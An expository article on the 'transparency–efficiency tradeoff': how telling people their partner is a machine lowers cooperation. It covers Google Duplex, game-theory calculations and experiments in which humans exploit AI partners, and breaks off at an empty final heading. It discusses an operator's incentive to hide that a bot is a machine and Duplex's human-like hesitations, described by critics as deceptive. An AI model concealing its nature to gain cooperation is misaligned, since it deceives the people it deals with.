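# The cooperation cost of telling people that their partner is a machine

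## What disclosure is and how its cost is measured

Identity disclosure means telling a person that their partner is a machine. The partner may be a voice on the telephone, a sales agent in a chat window or the other player in a laboratory game. People often cooperate less once they know, which gives the machine's operator a reason not to tell them. Researchers have measured this drop in cooperation in games, bargaining experiments and field trials. California and the European Union have made some disclosures compulsory. Identity disclosure does not include explaining how the machine reaches its decisions, although writers on AI use the word "transparency" for both.

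Google Duplex, a system that telephones businesses to book tables and haircuts for its user, brought the issue to wide public attention. In May 2018 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played recordings of its calls at a developer conference. The people who answered, at a hair salon and a restaurant, apparently had no idea that they were talking to a machine (Meyer, 2018, *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*).

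Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, explained that Google had trained Duplex's neural network on anonymised phone calls. The system could handle a few narrow tasks but not a general conversation, and a human operator took over any booking it could not finish. The engineers worked to make it sound natural. It said "hmm" and "uh" while the software was still processing. It could answer a simple "hello?" in under a tenth of a second, but the engineers sometimes added a delay before it replied to a complicated sentence, because an instant reply sounded wrong. Leviathan and Matias called transparency a key part of the service but left its form to later experiments.

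The hesitations caused much of the anger. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Meyer quotes, called it "horrifying" that the system added them to deceive the person on the line while the audience cheered. On 10 May, two days after the announcement, Google promised a version "with disclosure built-in". Scientific American reported that when Google began testing the system with real businesses, the voice first said that it was the Google Assistant and that the call was automated.

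Google said in *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier*, a post from the pandemic years, that it always discloses, that Duplex had made more than a million bookings, and that 99 percent of calls were fully automated. In November 2026 Google announced that Duplex now works inside the Gemini app, which has more than a billion monthly users. The calling feature covers all but five US states, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*. Faisal (2026) reported in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* that every call still begins by stating that an automated system is calling from Google, and that businesses can opt out.

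None of these figures measures the effect of the announcement. Some people may hang up when they hear it, and a count of completed bookings doesn't show how many more tables Duplex would have booked without it. Measuring the effect requires comparing calls with and without the announcement, and an agreed way of scoring the results.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research measures cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), a laboratory experiment in which students played against the language model GPT-5.2 or against each other. Anwar and Georgalos took the payoffs from an earlier experiment between humans by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler. Each cell lists the participant's points first and the partner's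 second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Participant defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

In a single round, a player always earns more by defecting: 37 instead of 30 if the partner cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players reason this way, they earn 17 each instead of the 30 each they could have earned by cooperating.

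Repetition changes the sum, because a player who defects now may pay for it later. Suppose both players follow an unforgiving rule, which game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects once, then defect for good. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the present one. A player who defects gains 37 − 30 = 7 points at once and then loses 30 − 17 = 13 points in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating pays when

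13 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 7, which is the same as δ ≥ (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 0.35.

Anwar and Georgalos set δ, the chance of another round, at 0.8, well above the threshold, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Over five rounds, steady cooperation earns 150 points, and defecting from the start earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. If δ were only 0.2, defecting would earn more on average, about 41 points compared with 37.5 for cooperating.

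Even above the threshold, cooperation isn't guaranteed. Two players who always defect also have no reason to change, since one who cooperated alone would get 0. Anwar and Georgalos point out that the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do, and a label such as "human" or "AI" can change those expectations.

Suppose that in the same example, with δ still at 0.8, a player thinks her partner will either follow grim trigger or defect in every round. If she follows grim trigger, she earns 150 points against a partner who does the same and 68 against a constant defector. If she always defects, she earns 105 and 85. Grim trigger is the better choice as long as she thinks the chance that her partner follows it is at least 17/62, or about 27 percent. A player who puts that chance at 35 percent for a human stranger and 20 percent for a machine should therefore cooperate with the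 human and defect against the machine, although the payoffs are identical.

Expectations probably explain only part of the drop in cooperation. According to earlier work that Anwar and Georgalos review, people in one-shot games without communication expect an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human but still cooperate with it less. They also feel less guilt about exploiting it, which even a perfect record of cooperation by the machine would not change.

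### Disclosure cost and machine penalty

Two quantities in this literature are easy to confuse. The **disclosure cost** is the cooperation (or other result) a bot gets when hidden minus what it gets when disclosed. A bot is hidden when its partner believes it is human, either because the partner was told so or because the partner wasn't told otherwise. The **machine penalty** is the cooperation people give a partner they believe is human minus what they give a partner they believe is a machine.

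Most studies of the machine penalty label partners truthfully, so the groups differ in both the label and the way the partner plays. An invented example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose that people cooperate in 50 percent of rounds with partners they correctly believe to be human, and that researchers test three bots, each both hidden and disclosed.

| | Cooperation when hidden | Cooperation when disclosed | Disclosure cost | Machine penalty |
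|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Bot B | 70% | 55% | 15 points | −5 points |
| Bot C | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 10 points |

Bot B is so good at drawing out cooperation that people cooperate with it more than with another human, even when they know it is a machine. A study comparing the openly labelled bot with a human partner would find no machine penalty, but its operator would still gain 15 points by hiding that it is a machine. Bot C plays badly and does worse than a human, but its disclosure cost is zero because people respond to its play and ignore the label. The machine penalty equals the disclosure cost minus the hidden bot's advantage over a human. For bot A, that is 15 − 10 = 5. The two are equal only when the hidden bot does exactly as well as a human, or when researchers put both labels on the same partner.

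The two measures also inform different decisions. A restaurant chain deciding whether to replace its telephone staff with an openly artificial voice needs to know the machine penalty. If it already uses the voice, it needs the disclosure cost to know how much cooperation it loses by announcing at the start of each call that the voice is artificial. The temptation to conceal this also depends on the disclosure cost.

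Duplex shows how easy it is to make the wrong comparison. In November 2018 VentureBeat published a recording of a Duplex call in which the caller didn't mention automation, so Google seemed to have dropped its promise. The caller turned out to be a human, because Google was using human operators for some calls as a "manual baseline". The operators said only that they were calling from Google, while the automated calls included an announcement that they were automated. Comparing the two groups' booking rates would have shown how an announced machine performs against a person, but it could not have separated the effect of the announcement from differences in skill between the software and the operators.

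To measure the disclosure cost cleanly, researchers need a comparison group of people who deal with a bot and do not know it. They can get one only by lying or by saying nothing about the partner. Experimental economists mostly refuse to lie to participants, arguing that people who expect lies stop taking the instructions seriously. Anwar and Georgalos, for instance, told everyone the truth. Participants who faced GPT-5.2 read that their partner was an AI chatbot, and the others read that it was another participant. Their experiment can therefore measure a machine penalty but not a disclosure cost, and the same is true of most studies.

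Saying nothing is the milder course, but some participants will guess that their partner is a machine, which makes the measured cost too small. If the true disclosure cost is 15 points, and a third of the uninformed group suspects a machine and behaves as if told, the measured gap is only 10 points. This bias has presumably grown since 2018, as more people have received phone calls from machines. Researchers who say nothing should at least ask participants afterwards what they thought their partner was. Researchers also cannot simply test each person under both conditions and vary the order, because someone who has learned that the partner is a bot can no longer serve as an uninformed participant.

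The fullest design gives both true and false labels to both kinds of partner, so some people play a bot they believe is human and others play a human they believe is a bot. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that this separates how well the machine performs from the effect of people believing it is a machine. Their example is the 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, which was partly motivated by Duplex.

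### What "efficiency" stands for

The field calls this problem the transparency–efficiency tradeoff, after the title of that paper. The term refers to the claim that a bot must give up some performance to be open about what it is. In the games, "efficiency" usually means the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which participants choose the cooperative option. Elsewhere it can mean that two sides reached an agreement, that a customer bought something, or that the person who picked up the phone did what the caller asked. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues limited their own result to cooperation in a social dilemma, and named speed and customer satisfaction as measures that others should try.

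These outcomes are not equally good for the person dealing with the machine. Cooperation is the most defensible of them, but the payoff table gives some reason for caution even there. If a participant switches from defecting to cooperating against a partner who cooperates, she loses 7 points in that round and the partner gains 30. If she makes the same switch against a partner who defects, she loses 17 and the partner gains 20. The total rises in both cases, but the immediate gain goes entirely to the partner. She comes out ahead only if her cooperation keeps the partner cooperating in later rounds.

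Whether people earn more by cooperating depends on the bot. The bot in the 2019 experiment was a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation and punished prolonged defection, and participants who cooperated more with it also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). A bot built to exploit trusting people could get them to cooperate just as often for a while and leave them poorer. Some researchers count only the rounds in which both sides cooperate, which guards against this. But that figure also rises when the machine defects less and people behave exactly as before, so it is a worse measure of how people treat machines.

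Counting agreements does not measure how good their terms are. If a bot offers someone £2 out of £10 and she accepts, the experimenter records a deal, and she is £2 better off than with no deal. But she might have got £4 by holding out, and a bot that wins quick acceptance of low offers would look efficient on this measure. Purchases are an even more doubtful measure, because a sale is by definition a gain to the seller, while the buyer gains only if the product is worth the price to her. Sales figures don't show whether it is. If fewer people buy after hearing that the voice is artificial, some may have turned down a good product out of prejudice, and others may have avoided a pitch that would have worked on them only because they thought a person was making it.

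Disclosure can reduce or increase people's cooperation on calls. If a restaurant hangs up on Duplex because it announces that it is a machine, the restaurant loses a customer and the customer doesn't get a table, so disclosure may hurt both sides. Similarly, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues describe a help desk where callers wait for a human although the bot would have solved the problem sooner. They also suggest that people may find it easier to give negative feedback to a machine, because they don't have to worry about hurting anyone's feelings. A company that collects complaints might then get more of them with a disclosed bot than with a hidden one, which would make its disclosure cost negative.

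## The experiment that gave people false information about their partner

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, either with another participant or with a bot. The sessions ran from 2 December 2017 to 13 January 2018, ending almost four months before Google showed Duplex to the public, so the row over Duplex can't have affected the experiment. It did influence how the researchers presented their results in 2019.

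The researchers gave about half of the participants a false label for their partner. Of the 350 people who played with another human, they told 170 that the partner was human and 180 that it was a bot. Of the 348 who played with the bot, they told 188 that it was a bot and 160 that it was human. Ethics committees at MIT and at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi approved the study.

The article calls the assignment random, but the reporting summary published with it describes a rotation in which the first two people to sign up played each other, the third played the bot, and the pattern repeated. Strictly following this rule would have put twice as many people with humans as with bots, but the two groups were almost equal, so the description is probably incomplete. This is unlikely to matter much, since participants couldn't know their place in the queue.

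After the game, the researchers asked participants to recall what they had read about their partner. Ten answered incorrectly, and the researchers removed them and their partners from the data. This question tested whether participants remembered the information, not whether they believed it. Someone who remembered reading "human" could still suspect a program, which would make the measured drop in cooperation from disclosure too small. However, the bot's play probably did not reveal that it was a machine. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) tested a closely related bot that also exchanged messages with its partners, and many participants could not tell it from a human. Another 56 people dropped out or declined to take part, without giving reasons. If the word "bot" drove away more of them than the word "human" did, those who stayed were unusually friendly to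 machines, and the true drop in cooperation is again larger than the measured one.

### How the bot chose its moves

An algorithm called S++ chose the bot's moves. Crandall introduced it in 2014, in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, as a way of switching between ready-made strategies according to how well they score. The following example shows how S++ works in the common version of the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0.

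1. Before the first round, it computes a set of strategies from the payoff table. Some of them make an offer and enforce it, for example by cooperating until the partner profits from a defection, and then defecting until the profit is gone. Others play their part in an arrangement but never punish. One cautious strategy guards against the worst case, and another estimates the partner's habits and works out the best reply to them.
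2. It gives each strategy a "potential", the highest average payoff that the strategy could reasonably earn. It rules out every strategy whose potential is below the aspiration level, a running figure for the payoff per round that counts as good enough. In the 2019 experiment this level started at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.
3. It plays one of the remaining strategies for a few rounds.
4. It moves the aspiration level towards what it has just earned. After m rounds with an average payoff of R, the new level is λ^m × (old level) + (1 − λ^m) × R. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the level moves, and Crandall used 0.99.
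5. If R reached the aspiration level, S++ keeps the strategy. If R fell short, S++ keeps it with probability (R ÷ aspiration level)^m, and otherwise draws at random from the strategies that pass the test in step 2.

Suppose the bot offers steady cooperation and the partner cooperates once and then defects. The bot has earned 3 and 0, an average of 1.5, and its aspiration level falls to 2.97. The chance that it keeps its strategy is (1.5 ÷ 2.97)², or about one in four. Even if it draws again, steady cooperation is the only enforceable offer with a potential as high as its aspiration level, so the bot may well repeat the offer, which is how S++ can forgive a defection.

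A long run of poor rounds can lower a bot's aspiration level enough for it to consider offers other than steady cooperation. Crandall lists four offers that S++ can enforce in the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is worth 3 points a round, taking turns to exploit each other 2.5, alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection 2, and constant defection 1. A bot that averaged 2 points would finish 50 rounds with an aspiration level of 2.61, still too high for any offer except steady cooperation. If it averaged 1.5, its aspiration level would drop below 2.5 after 41 rounds, and turn-taking would become an option.

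People defect more when they know their partner is a bot, so the bot earns less, its aspiration level falls, and less cooperative strategies start to pass the test. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tracked the aspiration level through the game. It fell whenever the bot played people, and it fell further when the bot's identity was disclosed (t = −14.9). That t-statistic is probably inflated, because the regression seems to have treated every round as a separate observation. The level stayed much higher in simulated games between two copies of S++.

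The researchers chose S++ partly for its speed, since many learning algorithms need thousands of rounds to learn to cooperate. Crandall and colleagues had compared 25 algorithms in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds, and only S++ ranked near the top on all six measures at every length.

S++ had a more ordinary record against people. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, had 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdocs, play four games without knowing whether their partner was human. S++ earned about as much playing with them as they earned playing with each other. In what appears to be a later account of the same study, Crandall and colleagues report that S++ and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds, and that pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. Those games lasted 50 to 57 rounds, and the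 players did not know the length in advance, because a player who knows which round is the last has no reason to cooperate in it. The 2019 wording, "at least 50 rounds", suggests that players in that experiment did not know the length either.

### What the labels changed

Participants cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with the bot and 41 percent with humans, averaging over both labels. The bot did better mainly because it kept cooperation steady, while cooperation between humans declined as the game went on.

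The label made little measurable difference in the first round. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues estimated its effect with a regression on the log-odds of cooperating. Their estimates imply that someone who would cooperate with a supposed bot half of the time would cooperate with a supposed human 53 percent of the time in round 1, 62 percent in round 2 and 60 percent in round 3. Only the differences in rounds 2 and 3 were statistically significant. The estimates for those two rounds hold constant how often the partner had cooperated so far, so people treated partners with the same record differently depending on the label.

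The estimates are too imprecise to show that people start out neutral and become prejudiced once play begins. The estimated effect of calling the partner human was 0.13 in round 1, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be as high as 0.42, close to the 0.47 found for round 2. In round 2, the partner's earlier cooperation had about twice as large an effect (0.98) as the human label.

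Over the whole game, disclosure cost the bot about ten percentage points of cooperation. The article gives averages for each kind of partner and plots the four groups as curves. If the label made the same ten-point difference for both kinds of partner, the averages imply roughly these cooperation rates:

| | Participants believed "human" | Participants believed "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner was human** | 46% (170 people) | 36% (180 people) |
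| **Partner was the bot** | 51% (160 people) | 41% (188 people) |

On these figures, the disclosure cost is 51 − 41 = 10 points and the machine penalty is 46 − 41 = 5 points. The two differ by the hidden bot's advantage over a human, which is 51 − 46 = 5 points. Disclosure therefore removed all of the bot's advantage and left it doing worse than a person.

The ten-point loss is also uncertain. The label's effect over the full game had a z-value of 3.5, so the standard error was a little under a third of the estimate. The true loss could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 16 points.

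Participants cooperated less with supposed bots through all 50 rounds, and the regression showed no significant change in the label's effect as the game went on. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues read this as a prejudice that survives experience of a cooperative machine. That goes a little too far, because the bot was not equally cooperative in both groups. Its aspiration level fell faster when participants were told it was a bot, so those participants had less cooperation to learn from. A bot that played the same way under both labels would be a fairer test of whether people can get over their first impression.

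Because of this feedback, the ten points include both the label's direct effect on people and the effect of the bot's response to being treated worse. A firm that wants to know how much cooperation it would lose by disclosing needs the total, since its own bot may respond in a similar way. For a psychologist who wants to measure prejudice, the total is probably too high, and the comparisons in rounds 2 and 3 are more informative because they hold the partner's record constant. The feedback can't have been very strong, though, because cooperation with the disclosed bot stayed flat at a mediocre level instead of spiralling downwards.

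### What the false labels made it possible to see

For much of the game, the 188 people who knew that they were playing a bot cooperated less than the 170 who knew that they were playing a human. The gap closed towards the end because cooperation between humans had decayed. The 160 people who thought that the bot was human were still cooperating with it more than those who knew what it was. If the researchers had told everyone the truth, they would have had only the first two groups, and could reasonably have concluded that people distrust machines at first and then get used to them.

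Merely believing that their partner was a bot made people cooperate less. The 180 people who played a human but believed it was a bot cooperated less than people who knew that their partner was human. Because their partners played as humans ordinarily do, the difference can't be explained by the bot label drawing attention to something odd in a bot's play, such as abrupt changes of strategy. By the same logic, callers who mistake a human call-centre worker for a machine should be less helpful to that worker.

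The loss for humans labelled as bots may not measure prejudice alone either. If both members of a pair received the same label, as seems likely, then each thought the other was a machine. Each would have been more willing to defect, and each defection would have given the other a reason to defect back. The experiment also can't show whether the label "bot" hurts real bots more than it hurts humans, because the regression estimated a single effect of the label for both kinds of partner. The table above makes the same assumption.

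### The message that failed

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tested whether they could preserve cooperation without deceiving people. They truthfully told a further 190 participants that their partner was a bot, and added that, according to the data, players who treated it like a human got better results. These participants behaved essentially the same as those who had been told only that it was a bot. The researchers go on to ask whether people might consent to being deceived, a question they would not have needed to ask if the added message had restored cooperation.

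The advice was fair, since participants who cooperated more with the bot tended to earn more. But it was vague, because it did not explain that the bot would reward cooperation and punish prolonged defection, which a player would want to know when deciding whether to cooperate. It also set a low target. People who knew they had a human partner cooperated in somewhat under half of rounds, so a participant who followed the advice exactly would still have defected in most rounds. Participants also had to trust an anonymous experimenter's claim about a partner they had never met.

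The message may have had a benefit too small for this experiment to detect. If we guess that individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 30 points, a comparison of 190 people with 188 has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The message evidently did not recover the full ten points, but it might have recovered two or three. El-Showk's news report on the study says there was no difference, which is a stronger claim than groups of this size can support. The experiment also tested only one sentence, so a more specific explanation, or a demonstration of how the bot plays, might work better.

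### How far the result carries

These results all come from one algorithm, S++, which adapts to its partner and lowers its aspiration level when people defect. Disclosure could reduce cooperation by a quite different amount with another bot. A bot that always copied its partner's last move would not lower its aspiration level over time, and people might find it easier to understand. Disclosure might reduce cooperation far more with a bot that always cooperated, if people feel free to exploit a machine but hesitate to exploit a person.

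The players also could not talk. They saw only each other's moves, so at the start a participant knew almost nothing about the partner except the label. In a phone call or a chat, the partner's manner and competence would draw some attention away from the label. Crandall and colleagues found that letting players in these games send each other short preset messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between humans and between humans and their bot. But they hid the partner's identity throughout, so their result does not show whether messages reduce the loss of cooperation that occurs when people are told their partner is a machine. Later experiments took up that question.

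Not every interaction with a machine is a prisoner's dilemma. A restaurant that takes a booking from a bot gives up nothing by cooperating, whereas a player in this game gives up points every time she cooperates. Talal Rahwan, one of the senior researchers, said in *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019) that where the tradeoff exists is "an open research question". The label may also have changed who participants thought would get the partner's earnings. Cooperating with a human on Mechanical Turk earns another worker money, and participants may reasonably have assumed that a bot had no use for it. Some of the ten-point gap in cooperation could therefore reflect generosity towards people rather than distrust of machines.

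The date of the experiment also matters, because an American or Canadian crowd worker who read the word "bot" in the winter of 2017 had probably never held a fluent conversation with a machine, and might have pictured a simple script. People now are likely to think of a language model they use every week. They may expect it to be more competent or more cunning, and either expectation could change how much disclosure reduces cooperation. Repeating the experiment with S++ and the same payoffs would isolate that change, because only the people would be different.

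## Social dilemmas with partners truthfully labelled as machines

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues showed that the label "bot" lowers cooperation, but they could not tell from their experiment why. One possible reason is **distrust**, in which people expect a machine to defect and so defect to protect themselves. The player in the earlier example who put the chance of a cooperative machine at 20 percent defected out of distrust. The other is **exploitation**, in which people expect the machine to cooperate and take advantage of it more readily than they would of a person.

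Distrust of a partner and a wish to exploit it both lead people to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, so researchers can't tell the two motives apart from cooperation rates alone. They can instead ask participants what they expect their partner to do, or use games in which only one of the motives could make someone defect. The difference matters to anyone who runs an openly labelled bot, because a distrustful customer may start to cooperate once she learns that the bot is reliable, but a customer who is looking for someone to exploit will see that reliability as an opportunity.

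### Nine one-shot experiments

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used both methods in nine experiments with 1,975 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Each participant played one game once, with either another participant or a program, for a bonus of up to $2. The instructions truthfully identified the partner as a person or a program. The program cooperated as often as people in the same role had cooperated with each other.

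In most of the games, participants chose without seeing any of their partner's moves. Those who moved after their partner saw the same move whether it came from a person or the program. Only the label differed between the groups, so the machine penalty in these games equals the disclosure cost, even though the researchers lied to no one.

In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. A first player who cares only about her own points should pass if she thinks the chance of an even split is above 3/7, or 43 percent, so she would stop only out of distrust. Trust doesn't affect the second player's choice, because her partner has already cooperated.

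The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs, but both players chose at once, so either motive could lead to defection. In Chicken, mutual defection gives both players nothing and a lone cooperator gets 20 points, so someone who expects her partner to defect earns more by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 100 points and a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does. Nobody can gain by exploiting a partner, so a drop in cooperation would point to distrust, or to a wish to finish ahead of the machine even if that means earning fewer points.

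The researchers invented the last game, Reciprocity. If the first player passes, the second player can do her a favour that carries a risk and brings no possible gain. The first player then chooses between an even split and taking everything.

| Game and role | Motive that could lower cooperation | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | Distrust | 74% | 78% |
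| Stag Hunt | Distrust | 86% | 80% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Either | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | Exploitation | 69% | 56% |
| Trust, second player | Exploitation | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, last move | Exploitation | 43% | 22% |

Cooperation fell wherever a participant could profit at the AI's expense, and it fell most among second players in the Trust game, who knew that the AI had already cooperated. It did not fall significantly in the two roles where distrust was the only reason to cooperate less.

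The participants' predictions support the same conclusion. Among second players in the Trust game, 79 percent expected a human to cooperate and 83 percent expected an AI to. The corresponding figures were 67 and 70 percent in Chicken, and 78 and 79 percent in the Stag Hunt. Participants expected noticeably less cooperation from the AI only in the prisoner's dilemma, at 52 percent compared with 59 percent for a human, and that difference was not significant.

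With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is around 14 points, so some distrust may have been present. But if people facing the AI had been as optimistic as those facing a human, their cooperation would have risen by only about 3 points of the 13-point gap. This estimate is based on how often people cooperated given what they expected. Of the participants who expected cooperation, 71 percent cooperated with a human and 54 percent with an AI. Of those who expected defection, about one in six cooperated with either.

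The results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken are weaker than they look, because Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests. With two-tailed tests, both would fall just outside the usual 5 percent threshold. The evidence for the 41-point gap among second players in the Trust game is much stronger, since chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a million experiments.

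The instructions may also have encouraged trust. They said that the developers were making the AI sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions in much the same way as people are, and a participant could take this to mean that it would cooperate as a person would. Four of the nine experiments tested this by giving some participants no such description and giving others the description plus a statement that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Neither group expected less cooperation from the AI than from a human, and both still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken, more people cooperated than before, which the researchers attributed partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

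The Reciprocity game shows most clearly what people felt. Nearly all first players (91 percent) trusted the AI enough to pass it the decision. When the AI instead passed the decision to a person, 78 percent took everything, compared with 57 percent when a human had passed it. They also reported much less guilt when they had exploited an AI. *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had reported the same difference in guilt five years earlier. Even people who cooperated with an AI were more likely to give selfish reasons, while those who cooperated with a human more often mentioned mutual benefit.

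Ordinary hostility to outsiders does not fit this pattern, because people who cooperate less with outsiders generally also expect less cooperation from them. Karpus and colleagues suggest two other explanations but test neither. People may not mind getting a larger payoff than a machine does. Or they may feel no obligation to return a machine's cooperation, because it was built to act that way and did not have to resist temptation as a person would.

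### Ten-round games in Spain

People's motives are easier to infer from one-shot games, but most dealings with a commercial bot involve more than one move. In *Exploiting the machine* (working paper 2025, journal version 2026), Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues had 346 students in Spain play both one-shot and ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The artificial agent imitated human play, and its earnings went to real participants.

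The students cooperated equally with humans and with the agent in one-shot games. In the later repeated games, they cooperated about 15 percentage points less with the agent, although they expected similar cooperation from both. They also defected while expecting their partner to cooperate, which the researchers count as exploitation, more often with the agent than with each other.

The one-shot result conflicts only mildly with the American one, because the 13-point gap in the American prisoner's dilemma was close to the threshold of significance. The students may also have been more considerate because a real person would receive the agent's earnings, but if so, this did not last into the repeated games. A human beneficiary may matter more in bargaining, where people directly decide how much the other side gets.

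Repeated games also make exploitation harder to interpret, because a player has to think about how the partner will react. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, defecting against a cooperator gains 7 points. If retaliation means one round of mutual defection, which loses 13 points, then defecting raises a player's expected score when the chance of retaliation is below 7/13, or about 54 percent. A player who thinks that a human would retaliate 70 percent of the time and a machine only 40 percent therefore has reason to exploit only the machine, even if she would feel equally guilty about exploiting either.

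This player would count as an exploiter, since she defects against a partner she expects to cooperate. But she defects because she believes the machine will not retaliate, and asking her to predict its next move would not reveal that belief. The belief could not have affected play in the American one-shot games, because the partner had no chance to retaliate after the last move. Low guilt is therefore a well-supported explanation for the one-shot results, while the Spanish results could also be explained by an expectation of leniency.

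Both studies predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The American study appeared in June 2021, and the Spanish sessions took place in April 2022.

### The United States and Japan

If exploitation depends on how people feel about the machine, it should vary with those feelings. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan between June and August 2021, using translated instructions and comparable stakes. They compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played the same games in the 2021 study, so only the Japanese data are new.

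| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Distrust can't explain the difference between the countries. Among Japanese second players, 70 percent predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 82 percent for a human, while Americans expected slightly more cooperation from the AI than from a human. If distrust were the cause, Japan should have had the larger cooperation gap.

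The participants' feelings fit the behaviour better. After the game, everyone rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a human rated their guilt at 1.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for those who had exploited an AI. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a human. Japanese participants also felt angrier, more disappointed and less happy about exploiting an AI than Americans did.

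The American difference in guilt is probably larger than the ratings suggest, because only people who had exploited their partner rated how it felt. Only a quarter of American second players exploited a human, while two thirds exploited an AI. The players who cooperated were presumably those who would have felt most guilty, and more of them are missing from the ratings in the group with human partners. The ratings still can't prove that guilt restrained anyone, because participants gave them after they had chosen and seen the result.

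The article's summary overstates the result when it describes exploitation as absent in Japan. Across the two games combined, 69 percent of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with a human and 61 percent with an AI. The researchers calculate that their study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size if it was real. There is good evidence that the gap in the Trust game is smaller in Japan than in the United States (p = 0.006), but in the prisoner's dilemma the difference between the countries could easily be due to chance.

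Two samples of online workers are not enough to establish what about Japan explains the difference. Karpus and colleagues mention surveys in which Japanese people are more willing than Americans to believe that robots have emotions. They also suggest that Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation, or may be more inclined to picture a human who benefits from the machine's success. The Japanese participants were about ten years older than the average for the full American study, but the Trust game result held after controlling for age and gender.

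### Rule-based programs and language models

People may treat a simple script differently from a language model. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 people aged 18 to 29, most of whom used language models almost every day. Each person played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each of three partners, labelled as a human, a rule-based program and a language model. All three partners were GPT-4 Turbo, so two of the labels were false, and the experiment directly measures how much disclosure reduces cooperation.

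Participants cooperated in 54.0 percent of rounds with the supposed human, 47.5 percent with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7 percent with the openly labelled language model. Labelling the partner as a machine thus lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points, and calling the machine a language model instead of a set of rules made almost no difference to the average. Familiarity with language models had evidently not removed the effect of the label.

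These figures are rough because the study had only 30 participants. The paper is also unclear about the order of the sessions. One passage says it was random, while another says the experimenter played the human in the third session. If the "human" always came last, practice could explain some of the difference.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the men, which seems right only for the rule-based label. Men cooperated 58 percent of the time with the supposed human, 51 percent with the language model and 42 percent with the rule-based program. The overall averages imply that women's rates were about 50, 44 and 53 percent. So women also cooperated less with the language model than with the supposed human, by about 5 points compared with 7 for men, but they were not put off by the rule-based program. (The paper prints 42.4 percent for women with the language model. That figure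 duplicates the men's result for the rule-based program, down to the standard deviation, and does not fit the overall average.)

Participants cooperated at almost the same average rate with the two kinds of machine, but in interviews they described quite different approaches. They said that they defected early against the "rule-based" program to find its pattern, and one remarked that it could not receive any money. They were more careful with the language model. One worried that it would label them a traitor and be hard to win back, and another hoped to "cultivate a cooperative LLM agent". These comments support the idea that in repeated games people consider how a partner will respond as well as whether they owe it anything.

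They also blamed the language model when it defected, and 83 percent condemned it more than the other machine for a betrayal. Likewise, Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, describes experiments with more than 6,000 people, who paid to punish unfair machines as often as they paid to punish unfair humans. People evidently expect some fairness from a machine, even when they feel little need to be fair to it themselves. Yasseri and colleagues accordingly treat responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to return a favour as separate parts of cooperation. The label seems to weaken mainly the sense of obligation.

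### What people expect, and why reassurance may not help

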